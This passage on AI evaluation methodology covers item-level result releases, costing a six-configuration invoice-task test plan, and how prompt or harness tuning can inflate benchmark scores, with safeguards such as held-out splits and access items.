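The last item matters most for comparing configurations. If only the totals are published, a rise from 31 tasks to 42 looks like a general improvement, and outside readers can't tell whether all 11 extra tasks were arithmetic. NIST's draft, as Princeton quotes it, asks evaluators only to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing such data should be the default. The paper's archive,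 OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Each response is stored with the original item, the version the model received, and the model's settings and tools. METR also publishes the raw data and analysis code for its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Publishing the tasks lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the documents private and publishing each result under a task number, with a label such as "arithmetic" or "wording". Other researchers could then refit the equation to find the interpreter's effect, but they would have to trust the labels.

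### Cost

At an illustrative $2 per run, the full plan costs $6,480. Running the access items first limits waste, because a model that fails them in a configuration shouldn't attempt the 60 tasks there until someone fixes the problem. If the budget is too small, each model can attempt half of the tasks in each configuration, in rotation, so that every task still appears in all six configurations. This cuts the main test to 1,080 runs, and a mixed-effects model can account for the missing runs, though with wider margins of error. Dropping harness C would save 720 runs but leave the claim about other harnesses untested.

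Labour may cost more than computing. In 2024 METR hoped that its protocol for drawing out a model's abilities could be completed within a month by a small, experienced team, but warned that finding and correcting a model's failures might take a lot of work. Testing six configurations means repeating some of that work for each one.

### The risk of tuning the outcome

An evaluator who adapts a task to each system can favour one of them without meaning to. CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI disclosed this and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 came second of five models with 97.8%, and the lowest score was 95.0%. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would probably have come last.

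Even useless adaptations can raise a score if the evaluator tries enough of them. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of 60 tasks, and the evaluator tries ten equally good prompts. The best of the ten will score about 60% on average. If the evaluator reran that prompt, the model would score about 50% on average.

*HarnessCompass* (2026) found that a harness raised scores less on fresh tasks than on the tasks used to improve it. The researchers improved the harness automatically while it ran GPT-5.4, then froze it and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in it. Sonnet's score rose from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tasks used for the improvements, but only from 70.2% to 73.6% on other tasks. The published averages imply that the first group held only about a tenth of the tasks, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, the 3.4-point gain on the other tasks is the better estimate of how much the harness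 helps on new tasks.

The International Network calls tuning on the items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but says the number of items matters more than the percentage. With 60 invoices, this split would leave only 12 to 18 for the final test, so it would be better to write extra invoices for tuning.

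The invoice plan can be stricter, because adaptation is meant to remove obstacles and the access items already measure those. The evaluator can adapt each system using only the access items, with the same limit on attempts, and stop as soon as the system passes. Nobody sees invoice scores until all settings are final. A developer that thinks its model needs more help has to name the obstacle and propose an access item that shows it.

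An adaptation can still give away answers. A text version of the screen written for one model might label a field "disputed amount" where the screenshot shows only a number. The evaluator can check for this by showing a person the adapted invoice but not the purchase order. If that person finds the field with the error more often than someone who sees only the screenshot, the text contains a hint and the evaluator has to rewrite it.
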